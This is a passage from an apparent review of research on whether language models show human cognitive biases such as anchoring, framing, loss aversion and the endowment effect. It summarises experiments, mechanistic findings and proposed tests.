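Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the answers' probabilities. The prompt had four parts, including the anchor, so there were eight combinations of the other three. The anchor's contribution, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in an answer's log-probability from adding the anchor to each combination. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total effect, so they do not give the anchor's share of the shift.

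In GPT-Neo-125M, high anchors usually raised the estimate but contributed less than low anchors by this measure. Both can be true because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 possible answers. An anchor that made every answer more probable by the same factor would have a large average contribution but no effect on the estimate. The shifts in the estimates are therefore better evidence of anchoring than the contributions.

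In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the internal connections that carry the effect. They gave 100 questions, each with nine possible answers, to two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and to their instruction-trained versions. Each question came with a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low anchor, a high anchor or, as a control, a row of Xs. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49.

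All four models shifted their estimates towards the anchors. High anchors raised Qwen's average estimate by 13 per cent of the range of possible answers before post-training and 20 per cent after. They raised Llama's by 4 per cent of the range before post-training and 2 per cent after. Anchoring was present before post-training, which strengthened it in Qwen but had no consistent effect in Llama.

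Owusu and colleagues then ranked the connections between the models' components by how much each affected whether a model favored the correct answer or the anchor. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the activity on the top-ranked connections, and replaced the rest with activity from the anchored prompt. If the top-ranked connections carry the anchor's influence, the model should still behave as though it had seen no anchor, and it largely did. About two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for high and low anchors. Connections identified with one kind of anchor also worked almost as well for the other, so a model seems to process both in much the same way.

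In Llama, the most important of these connections were in the earlier layers. Huang and colleagues had similarly found, in a different experiment on the instruction-trained Llama, that the anchor's influence was visible only before the middle layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow. But in Qwen the important connections were in the middle and later layers, so their conclusion doesn't hold for language models in general.

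This method can't fully separate anchoring from copying. The anchor was one of the nine answers, and Owusu and colleagues ranked connections by their effect on that answer's score. Highly ranked connections might make the model more likely to repeat a number that has just appeared, without changing the probabilities of nearby values.

### Comparison with explanations of human anchoring

The insufficient-adjustment account describes a step-by-step search, and nothing in these experiments resembles one when a model answers immediately. A reasoning model could search this way in writing, by starting from 150 books and revising the number down. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it showed little anchoring. This correlation fits the idea that reasoning from the anchor causes the bias, but doesn't prove it.

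Selective accessibility has a closer parallel in a language model. Asking whether John has more than 150 books could strengthen associations with full shelves and keen readers, and the model would then predict a number that fits them. Huang and colleagues suggest this as a partial analogy. But it doesn't explain why a remark about a slot machine affects small models' estimates of a pelican's weight, since the remark gives them no reason to associate pelicans with heaviness. A better test would follow Strack and Mussweiler in changing the second question so that the facts made accessible by the first no longer apply.

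If scale distortion were the cause, a model would give a lower weight in pounds for a giraffe after a low anchor but would still describe the animal the same way. Researchers could test this by asking for the answer in words. Owusu and colleagues tried offering models only two options, a format in which Röseler and colleagues' human participants showed no anchoring. Results varied by model. The low and high anchors both had the expected effect on 87 per cent of questions for the base version of Llama, but on only 2 per cent for the instruction-trained version of Qwen.

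The anchor's effect on the scores of nearby numbers therefore doesn't fit any of the three accounts well. It is associative in the broad sense that it depends on what a cue makes more probable, but it doesn't require facts about the object or a scale.

### Is it rational to use the only number available?

In PsyAgentBench, gpt-oss-120B roughly repeated the anchor when estimating invented quantities. This may have been reasonable, since it had no other number to use.

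How far a person or model should move towards a suggested figure depends on how reliable the figure is. Let K be the variance of the error in their own estimate and N the variance of the error in the suggested figure. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate gives the suggested figure a weight of K/(K + N). High and low figures from the same source should therefore produce an anchoring index of K/(K + N), which is 0.5 if K and N are equal and 0.1 if N is nine times K. But a random number has no connection with the truth, so its weight should be zero however little they know.

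Not knowing the answer therefore justifies anchoring only when the number could be evidence. It doesn't justify much of the anchoring in the bartender experiment, because ChatGPT itself chose the number at random. Unlike a number from a slot machine, the range could still be a slight hint, since someone who asks for a number between 100 and 200 may have a large collection in mind.

The defence is much stronger in a negotiation, where an opening price is usually evidence of what the seller will accept. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain twice over each of 161 items from classified advertisements. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. With GPT-4o on both sides, this lowered the buyer's score by 0.38 on a scale where 1 means the buyer got its own target price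 and 0 means it paid the most it should accept.

In one negotiation, the seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They agreed on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when the seller opened at $2,750. The final price rose by $300 while the opening price rose by only $200, so anchoring on the opening price is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder. In 32 of the 50 pairs of negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4o buyers were more satisfied after paying the higher price. The researchers suggest that the buyers counted the discount from a high opening price as a success.

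Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. Here too, an earlier score could be evidence, so a grader might reasonably consider it, but a second opinion is of little use if it depends on the first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included an earlier score and other details of a previous evaluation. The largest drop was 0.706 points, in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other details may also have contributed to the lower grades.

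Models take some account of what a number is for. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested six models that score images, with a number from 0 to 10 placed in each image. The number accounted for between 18 and 77 per cent of the variation in the scores. For three of the models, the experimenters also varied the wording around the number to suggest different purposes, which changed the size of the effect but never removed it. A rational judge would have ignored the number whenever its purpose was irrelevant to the score.

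### Reasoning and other remedies

If anchoring comes from a quick association, a model that reasons before answering might correct it. Takenami and colleagues tested this by using reasoning models as the buyer. An unusually high opening price lowered the score of Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, by 0.41, and the score of QwQ, a reasoning model built from it, by 0.26. But it lowered the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 by 0.40, about as much as GPT-4o's. Reasoning helped o1 only when the prompt included a warning about the seller's tactic, which reduced the drop to 0.20. The same warning eliminated the drop for QwQ.

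Simpler remedies have worked poorly. Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully about the question, which made little difference to anchoring after comparisons. Giving Llama-3.1-8B relevant background knowledge raised the share of questions on which irrelevant remarks affected it from 29 to 62 per cent. The most successful method was to have the model set out a standard for judging the question before answering. This cut the share of comparison questions on which Llama showed anchoring from 38 to 19 per cent, but made Qwen2.5-7B more susceptible to irrelevant remarks.

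### Results on current models

The best recent test of the rational defence is Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). Jhang presented the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. For each of 50 factual questions, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so it measures ratios instead of differences.

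With random numbers, the small model Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates were roughly 2.15 times as high after high anchors as after low ones, when the anchors differed by a factor of 2.25. The prompt said the numbers were random, so this can't be a sensible use of evidence. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models did not all respond the same way when the prompt instead attributed the numbers to a reliable source.

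These results suggest that the strongest models hardly anchor on random numbers when answering factual questions, but they may have known the answers. A preliminary check found this problem with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive and did not run the planned significance tests on them. The planned tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b found no significant anchoring on random numbers, but this doesn't show that the effect is zero.

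Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one, reasoning that an average might be less biased. This lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

Numeric anchoring also distorts evaluations that count the errors a model detects, according to *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026).

### What a test with graded knowledge would have to show

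The existing experiments mostly use facts that strong models can recall or quantities that no model could determine. A fair comparison with people would need questions between these extremes and variation in how much relevant information the model has.

Invented quantities would make this possible without contamination. For example, researchers could describe a fictional animal in the prompt and give the weights of one, four or sixteen specimens. They would then mention a high or low number, presented either as random or as a competent zoologist's estimate, and ask for the species' average weight. People would answer the same questions.

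A rational model would move its estimate towards the zoologist's, but by less as the number of specimens grew, and would ignore the random number. If the model had a bias like people's, the random number would affect its estimates even with four or sixteen specimens. An effect that appeared only with one specimen would still be an error, but it would fit the simple push on the scores described above, which has the most effect when the model is unsure. Researchers would have to measure the model's confidence separately from its accuracy, because Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that confidence is what protects it from anchoring.

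Researchers would also need to look at individual answers. An average anchoring index of 0.5 could mean that the model moves halfway to the anchor every time, or that it repeats the anchor in half of the trials and ignores it in the rest. If the answers cluster on the anchor, the model is probably copying the number, and explaining that would not require a theory of human anchoring.

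## Framing

Psychologists disagree about whether framing, unlike anchoring, depends on emotion, so we can't tell from a model's answers what kind of bias framing is. A model that shows a framing effect may have learned which words go together, or the way worried people write and choose. If a model shows no effect, it may lack that worry, or post-training may have taught it to work through the numbers. Experiments on models can still show whether wording alone can shift an answer.

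### Three kinds of framing

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a 1998 classification by Levin and colleagues, which distinguishes attribute framing, risky-choice framing and goal framing. Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it. Researchers have also tested language models with loaded questions, which suggest their own answers.

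Attribute framing affects how people judge a single thing, such as a drug described by its survival or mortality rate. Suri and colleagues note that it sways even physicians. The linguistic explanation is that writers tend to use "survive" and "improve" in favourable passages and "die" and "fail" in unfavourable ones, so a model that predicts a rating from the surrounding words will predict a higher one after "survive".

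Risky-choice framing affects choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the disease problem, the certain option is described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die. A linguistic explanation has to account for a switch from the certain option to the gamble, not just a lower rating of the certain option. People and models may pick whichever option sounds better. The certain option sounds wholly good in the "saved" version and wholly bad in the "die" version, while the gamble sounds mixed in both. This would produce the usual switch without any fear of loss. But an option may sound better because it feels better, so an emotional explanation would predict the same switch.

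A loaded question can frame a choice without mentioning a gain or loss. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) showed models a post by someone who wanted to file a small claim against a national chain. They asked "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" and negative versions such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" The post stayed the same, so the right category did too. They wrote 54,756 such questions about law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, and found that a model could have high average accuracy but almost never answer every version correctly.

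That standard is strict. Each post or case produced an average of about 63 yes-or-no questions, and a model that got 95 per cent of them right, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right only about 4 per cent of the time. It may also be reasonable to treat a loaded question as a hint, because the person asking may know something.

### Early tests

Suri and colleagues tested attribute framing by asking ChatGPT to rate a medicine given to 100 patients. One prompt mentioned the 70 who improved, and the other mentioned the 30 who did not. ChatGPT rated the medicine 5 out of 7 in all 11 runs of the positive version and 4 in all 11 runs of the negative one. People's average ratings were 5.2 and 4.6, respectively.

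ChatGPT's larger gap doesn't show that it was more biased. It gave the same whole number every time for each framing, so a slight shift from just above 4.5 to just below would look the same as a large one. People were also asked to imagine that they were the doctor rating the medicine. ChatGPT objected to doing this, so Suri and colleagues asked it how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine, and it may have been predicting a doctor's bias.

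Suri and colleagues avoided the disease problem because it was probably in the training text, but *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) used it and varied the gamble's chance of success. When the chance was about one-third, as in the original problem, GPT-3 rarely gambled if the prompt was about saving people and gambled more often if it was about deaths. When the chance was high, it tended to gamble under both wordings.

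Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the original problem to ChatGPT and Google's Bard in March 2023, and again in August, when they added GPT-4. When first tested, all three models chose one programme when the outcomes were lives saved and the other when they were deaths. By August, Bard chose the same programme in both versions. These results are weak evidence of an inherited bias because Talboy and Fuller report one answer to each version per session, and they told the model to imagine being a human without reference materials, which invites it to imitate one.

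### Advice on important decisions

More recent experiments use new problems and many more of them. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks whether to take up a treatment, an investment, a course or a legal claim. The chance of success was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent. Each prompt gave the chance of success ("80% chance of success"), gave the chance of failure ("20% chance of not succeeding") or used a neutral wording, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

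Answers differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4 per cent of cases. Only 0.63 per cent switched between yes and no. Most changes were from "uncertain" to "no", or from "yes" to "uncertain", when the prompt mentioned failure. A user would therefore rarely get the opposite advice, but might well get more discouraging advice about the same risk if the prompt mentioned failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, in 22 per cent.

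Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran conversational versions of some scenarios three times on three of the models. Two answers to the same wording differed 7 per cent of the time, while answers to the gain and loss wordings differed 34 per cent of the time, so most of the effect is not random variation.

Stating both probabilities in a standard form was the most successful remedy, reducing the changes from 34 to 7 per cent. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the two prompts then contain the same information in nearly the same words. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced the changes only to 23 per cent.

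This is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem, because the model judges one action and isn't offered a certain alternative. The results fit the prediction that models will clearly show attribute framing. However, nobody gave the same scenarios to people, so we can't compare the size of the effect in models and humans.

### Certain outcomes and gambles

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested risky-choice framing with gain and loss versions of scenarios about a disease outbreak, a wildfire, a reserve fund and a storm that threatened municipal equipment. They also let the models read up to four of seven information cards about the options before choosing. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the certain option under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

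| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed a framing effect at least about as large as the typical human one, which Kühberger estimates at roughly 28 points. The prediction of a weak effect or none, based on the emotional explanation of risky-choice framing, was therefore wrong for these models.

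The cards reduced the effect in most models, but not necessarily by making them less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, which gave models inclined to gamble under the loss wording a reason to choose the safe option. Chandramouli and Gernand also used a different prompt format when there were no cards.

With cards, nearly all of the remaining effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the sentence "400 people will die for certain". In runs with that sentence, GPT-4.1 chose the certain option 73 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 66 per cent, compared with at least 96.7 per cent in every other scenario. The models may have recognised the disease problem or reacted to the mention of death. The two versions may also not be exact complements, for the same reason as in the original problem.

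Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When the students had opened at most one card, they chose the certain option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. But the students always read the outbreak and fund scenarios first, and always framed as gains, so the topics or the order could explain the difference.

All six models answered without reasoning first, which may matter. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. They report that reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were more sensitive to it than people were. In pairs of related models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to make the difference. This agrees with the PsyAgentBench result, where gpt-oss-120B, which also reasons before it answers, showed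 almost no framing effect when Bose didn't name the experiment.

However, the measure Ge and colleagues used makes the comparison with people hard to interpret. They count a chooser as consistent if its preference reverses when gains become losses. This works for a chooser who goes by expected value, because the gamble with the larger average win becomes the one with the larger average loss. But the measure can miss the pattern that made the disease problem famous. If 80 per cent of people play safe with gains and 80 per cent gamble with losses, as prospect theory might predict, they also get a perfect score for consistency.

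Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of framing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing, yet it changed its advice in 33 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' cases. A model can compare two gambles by calculating their expected values, but it often can't decide whether to recommend a treatment that way.

### Arithmetic with nothing to lose

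Every experiment so far involves an outcome that someone might welcome or dread. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested the effect of wording without such an outcome by giving six models 300 pairs of arithmetic problems. For example, one problem might describe the hours that Person A spends cleaning each week, and the other the hours that Person B spends. The model had to answer whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts also included a question, such as whether Person A spent more, or a remark that Person A often spends more, but neither addition changed the totals.

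Shafiei and colleagues measured how often models gave each answer when that answer was wrong. Without a cue, the models seldom wrongly answered "equal". When the prompt contained the word "equal", the rate rose as high as 94 per cent. The words "more" and "less" also drew most models towards the matching answer. Letting the models reason freely before answering brought most of the error rates below 30 per cent.

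The results for "more" and "less" are harder to interpret, because the correct label describes the second person while the cue may describe the first. A model that answers "more" to "Did Person A spend more?" may have the totals right but be describing the wrong person. Shafiei and colleagues found such mix-ups when models had to give their reasoning in a fixed format. The word "equal" avoids this problem because it applies to both people.

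Claude Sonnet 3.7 partly went against the pattern. It wrongly answered "more" in 58 per cent of possible cases after a closing remark containing "less", but in only 25 per cent after one containing "more". It may have been following the meaning of the remark rather than simply associating a word with an answer, since if Person A often spends less, Person B probably spends more. That inference is still a bad reason to ignore the arithmetic.

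The "equal" result matters for the sorting because it shows that wording can shift a model's answers even when nobody gains or loses anything. Neither loss aversion nor imitation of loss-averse people can explain that. The disease problem may work differently, but a framing effect alone isn't evidence that a model has learned anything about how losses feel.

### People and models reading the same sentences

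Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) made the largest direct comparison in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. They took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment. In their illustration, "I won the highest prize" becomes "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models then judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall.

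The models tended to change their judgment on the same sentences as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52. Adding a positive clause to a negative statement swayed people more than adding a negative clause to a positive one, and the same was true of every model except GPT-4o.

But losing all one's friends is new information, and a reader who takes it into account isn't being inconsistent. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues more generally that different answers are not evidence of failure if the two wordings might legitimately be read differently. By that standard, Suri and colleagues' small experiment tests framing bias better than Lior and colleagues' large one, because its two wordings, 70 improvements out of 100 and 30 failures to improve, describe the same result.

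### Where framing appears inside a model

A framing effect might begin as soon as a model processes the loaded words, or only as it chooses an answer. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Framing Matters*, using three small models and a range of moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. They rewrote each dilemma to emphasise certain values, stress the short or long term, or make an option more vivid, rather than comparing gains with losses.

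The framed wording changed 28.6 per cent of decisions on average. Paraphrases with no intended framing changed about 18 per cent, so much of the effect reflects a general instability under rewording. Emphasising values had the clearest effect. It changed 36 to 47 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for paraphrases. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

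Hwang and colleagues then used the logit lens, which scores the possible next tokens from a model's internal numbers at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. They measured how far the framing had moved the scores of the two options, and compared cases where the decision changed with cases where it didn't. The difference became large only in the middle to final layers. In one model, short-term wording also raised the scores of words such as "immediate" and "instantly".

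A changed decision is a change in the final scores, so some difference had to appear by the last layer. The finding is about the layer at which the difference appears, and the logit lens may miss an earlier effect that a model stores in a form unrelated to the next word. The finding also doesn't show whether the frame worked through anything like an emotion. To test that, researchers would have to identify a representation of fear, suppress it, and check whether the gap between gain and loss wording shrinks.

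### Frames in a second language

Framing effects can shrink when people use a foreign language, and the usual explanation is emotional distance. Suri and colleagues suggest another explanation, that framing depends partly on verbal patterns and associations, which have less influence in a foreign language. Language models could help test this because, although they have no mother tongue, they have usually learned from far more text in English than in, say, Swahili.

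If the gap between gain and loss wording shrank in the language with less training text, weaker verbal patterns would be enough to reduce framing, and Suri and colleagues' explanation would become more plausible as an account of framing in people. If the gap stayed the same, the model might be translating both wordings into concepts it uses in every language. That would count somewhat against the verbal explanation, but it wouldn't show that emotion causes the human effect. Researchers would also have to check that the model understands the problem equally well in both languages, because confused answers would shrink the gap too.

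There seems to be no good test yet of whether framing influences models less in a language other than English. The closest is one scenario in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), a border conflict described in French. Models chose to escalate 6.4 per cent of the time under the loss wording and 3.3 per cent under the gain wording, which was more often than in the English scenarios. The paper concludes that the French wording made escalation seem more acceptable, but this concerns how often the models escalated, not whether framing had less influence in French.

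Other experiments change the language without measuring the gain-loss gap in each language. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) translated Chinese financial questions into English and counted any change in the answers as a framing effect. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer as people from different countries who had read political messages. Prompting it in their native languages changed its answers but did not make them more like those of real participants.

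Language can greatly change a model's choices even without framing. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a Sonnet model launched a strike in 93 per cent of runs when it was prompted in English and told to reason in English. The rate fell to 37 per cent when the prompt stayed in English but the model was told to reason in Japanese. It was 7 per cent when both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese, which would leave little room for a difference between gain and loss wording. A fair test of framing across languages would therefore need problems on which the model is roughly undecided in each language, and bilingual people would need to answer the same problems.

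## Loss aversion, ownership and sunk costs

Researchers can learn little about loss aversion from most framing experiments, because λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, cancels out of problems like the disease problem. To measure λ, they need choices that set a possible gain against a possible loss. Text-trained models were predicted to show loss aversion, the endowment effect and the sunk-cost fallacy weakly or not at all.

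### A gamble that depends on λ

Prospect theory's value function gives a gain of x the value x^α and a loss of x the value −λ × x^α. The standard α is 0.88, but for small sums researchers often set it to 1, which makes value proportional to money.

When α is 1, a coin toss to win £6 or lose £5 has a value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × λ × 5, or 3 − 2.5λ. Someone with a λ of 1.96, the average in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, values the toss at −1.9 and refuses it. Someone with a λ of 1.07, the figure from Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis, values it at about +0.3 and accepts. People accept the toss if their λ is below 1.2. Setting α to 0.88 lowers that threshold only to 1.17, so the curve has little effect here.

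GPT-4o would accept, since Yechiam and Tarabeih put its λ at 1.09 when the prompt contained no paper on loss aversion.

### How models rate gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg asked whether models rate losses as more unpleasant than equal gains are pleasant, and whether their choices match those ratings. They tested nine post-trained models and one base model. In the rating task, the model guessed between two shapes for a stake of 20p to £12 and rated how it would feel about the win or the loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). In the choice task, it chose between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount, with sums from the same range.

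They collected the ratings in three ways. In single evaluation, each prompt contained one outcome. In the memory condition, the prompt also contained the model's earlier answers. In joint evaluation, one prompt listed all 40 outcomes. They tested only GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 in all three ways, with 30 runs of each.

Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve to each model's ratings, with separate values for gains and losses. For each model, the table gives the strength of feeling that the curve predicts for gaining or losing £1 in single evaluation (ignoring the minus sign for losses) and the λ from the model's choices.

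| Model | Winning £1 | Losing £1 | λ in choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 13.4 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 | 29.8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | 8.0 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 17.2 | 1.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 26.7 | 23.0 | 1.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 1.03 |

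Eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. The exception, Llama-3.1-70B, did so only for sums above about £2. Loss aversion would suggest the opposite, and people don't usually show this pattern either. In the study whose design Marks and Vollberg adapted, people rated gains and losses about equally. However, Marks and Vollberg note that some other studies have found that people feel small gains more strongly than small losses, and all the sums here were small.

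The ratings also rose very little with the amount. For GPT-4o-mini, winning 20p was nearly as good as winning £12.

The base model, Llama-3.1-405B, also weighted gains more heavily than losses. Its curves predict a rating of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Developers train assistants to sound positive, but a base model has had no such training, so that can't explain this result. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the source may be language itself. Positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in many languages, so a model that learned about feelings from words alone could pick up that positivity and miss that bad events tend to affect people more than good ones.

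If that is right, text did carry something about how winning and losing feel, but in distorted form. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one base model and an older prompt that didn't state the 50 per cent chance of winning. The provider withdrew the model before Marks and Vollberg could repeat the test.

### Why comparison made the ratings linear

When Kimi rated outcomes one at a time, its fitted ratings were about 18 for winning £1 and 29 for winning £10, so ten times the money raised the rating by only about 60 per cent. In the memory condition, the two ratings were about 11 and 40. In joint evaluation they were about 5 and 42, which is close to proportional to the amount won.

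Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model rating a single outcome can rely only on general associations. It rates a win highly because winning is good, but nothing in the prompt indicates whether £1 is a large or a small win for this task. Once the model sees other amounts, it can spread its ratings across the scale to match them. Similarly, a shopper may not know whether 12 megapixels is good for a camera until they see another camera with 20.

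Copying the amounts could also explain the straight line in the joint runs. In 25 of GPT-5-nano's 30 joint runs, the rating was the amount of money rounded to a whole number, +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. That produces a straight line without any judgment of feeling, and a long numbered list may encourage it. The memory condition is better evidence for the effect of comparison, because the model still rated one outcome at a time and the average curve still straightened. Individual runs in that condition varied widely, though, with some nearly linear and others almost flat apart from a jump between losses and gains.

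The models also tended to lose their preference for gains when they could compare outcomes. In joint evaluation, GPT-5-nano rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi rated losses slightly more intensely. A second task replaced the shapes with rises and falls in a share price. Both models again favoured gains when they rated outcomes one at a time, but showed no significant preference for gains when they could compare them.

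### Choices over the same sums

When the models made choices, λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, but both extremes come from models whose choices made little sense. GPT-4o-mini gambled more than half the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value (each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up). Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled, whether the odds were good or bad, and no version of prospect theory fitted its choices well. The other seven models had values between 1.03 and 1.19, and all of them would accept the toss that wins £6 or loses £5.

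When Gemini 3 Flash rated outcomes one at a time, it rated the good feeling from winning £1 (37.7) as stronger than the bad feeling from losing £10 (about 30). If its choices followed these ratings, it would accept an even chance of one or the other, but it rarely took a gamble with the lower expected value. A gamble always puts two outcomes side by side, and the ratings also lost their skew under comparison, so this mismatch doesn't show that the model stores feelings and values separately.

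To look for a more direct link, Marks and Vollberg included each model's own earlier ratings in the prompt when it made its choices. Sums of money explained GPT-5-nano's choices far better than the ratings did. For Kimi, the ratings explained choices better than a single money-based statistical model fitted to all 30 runs, but not better than one fitted separately to each run. Kimi's ratings may therefore have helped only because they captured differences between runs.

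Even a λ slightly above 1 may not indicate a dislike of losses. Most of the models usually took the sure option when it had the same expected value as the gamble. A model that compares expected values and takes the sure option when they are equal will refuse an even chance of winning or losing £5, and this alone pushes its estimated λ above 1.

Older models behaved differently. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models and 747 people a game of 90 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50:50 gamble. GPT-3.5 was more loss averse than the people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss averse, and GPT-4.1 weighted losses less than gains (λ below 1). *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ross and colleagues that found weaker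 prospect-theory biases in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

The decline is not universal. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a λ of 1.54 for a version of Qwen that was nearly risk-neutral when only gains were at stake. With that λ, the model would refuse the toss to win £6 or lose £5.

### Owning, selling and giving away

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several models for the endowment effect with ordinary objects such as a plain white mug, a notebook and a small umbrella. The model gave the lowest price it would accept for an object it had just received and, in a separate version, the highest price it would pay for the object when it didn't own it.

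Every model tested showed the reverse effect. Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, would sell for an average of $5.17 but pay $7.89.

The selling price may be lower than the buying price because selling suggests wanting to be rid of something. To test this, Tak and colleagues described the object as an unexpected gift that someone else had offered to buy. The average selling price was $4.13, a little above the $3.84 for an object that the model "wanted to get rid of", but still far below the buying price. They also suggest that training to be helpful may make models quote a fair price instead of a self-interested one, which would explain a low selling price better than a high buying price. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the model has learned the usual prices for buying and selling, since people tend to buy in shops and sell second-hand.

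Suri and colleagues found an apparently opposite result in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). ChatGPT tended to avoid discussing money, so they asked about a coin collector who had found an extremely rare coin two years ago and an identical one today, and had agreed to give one to a museum. ChatGPT kept the older coin in 37 of 40 trials, as did 34 of 40 people.

The two experiments measure different things. The collector owns both coins, so giving away either is a loss, and the experiment tests whether owning one for two years makes the collector value it more. Many people would call that sentiment, and it doesn't clearly violate any standard. ChatGPT's most common explanation was that the older coin had sentimental value, while most of the people mentioned attachment, nostalgia or a feeling of connection. Stories about treasured possessions are very common in writing, and the prompt asked ChatGPT to take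 the collector's perspective. A model could easily have learned how such a collector would choose without learning to ask a high price for a mug.

ChatGPT's reasons were also less consistent than its choices. It cited the older coin's historical significance as the reason for giving it away in three trials and for keeping it in three others.

Loss aversion may not cause the endowment effect even in people. Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened* reports that Gal, a critic of loss aversion, suspects most participants in experiments with mugs didn't care much about the mugs and were simply slow to trade. If inertia is the cause, a model answering a single question about price is unlikely to show the effect, whatever it has learned about loss.

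The evidence on sunk costs is even more limited. The best result is the near-zero score in PsyAgentBench, where the prompts made the right answer almost obvious. A harder test would leave the project's prospects uncertain and vary only the money already spent.

### Unknown odds and delayed rewards

In these experiments, the prediction failed most clearly for ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues offered the models a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mixture. The prediction was that the models would prefer the known urn weakly or not at all. Most of them chose it nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-trained version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral only because it chose by the order of the options.

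The preference may be weaker than it looks. Both urns offered the same prize, so a model that avoids uncertainty only to break a tie would choose the known urn every time. To measure how strongly the model avoids unknown odds, researchers would have to raise the prize for the mystery urn until the model switched. The problem is also famous, so the models' training text may have included both the urns and the usual human choice.

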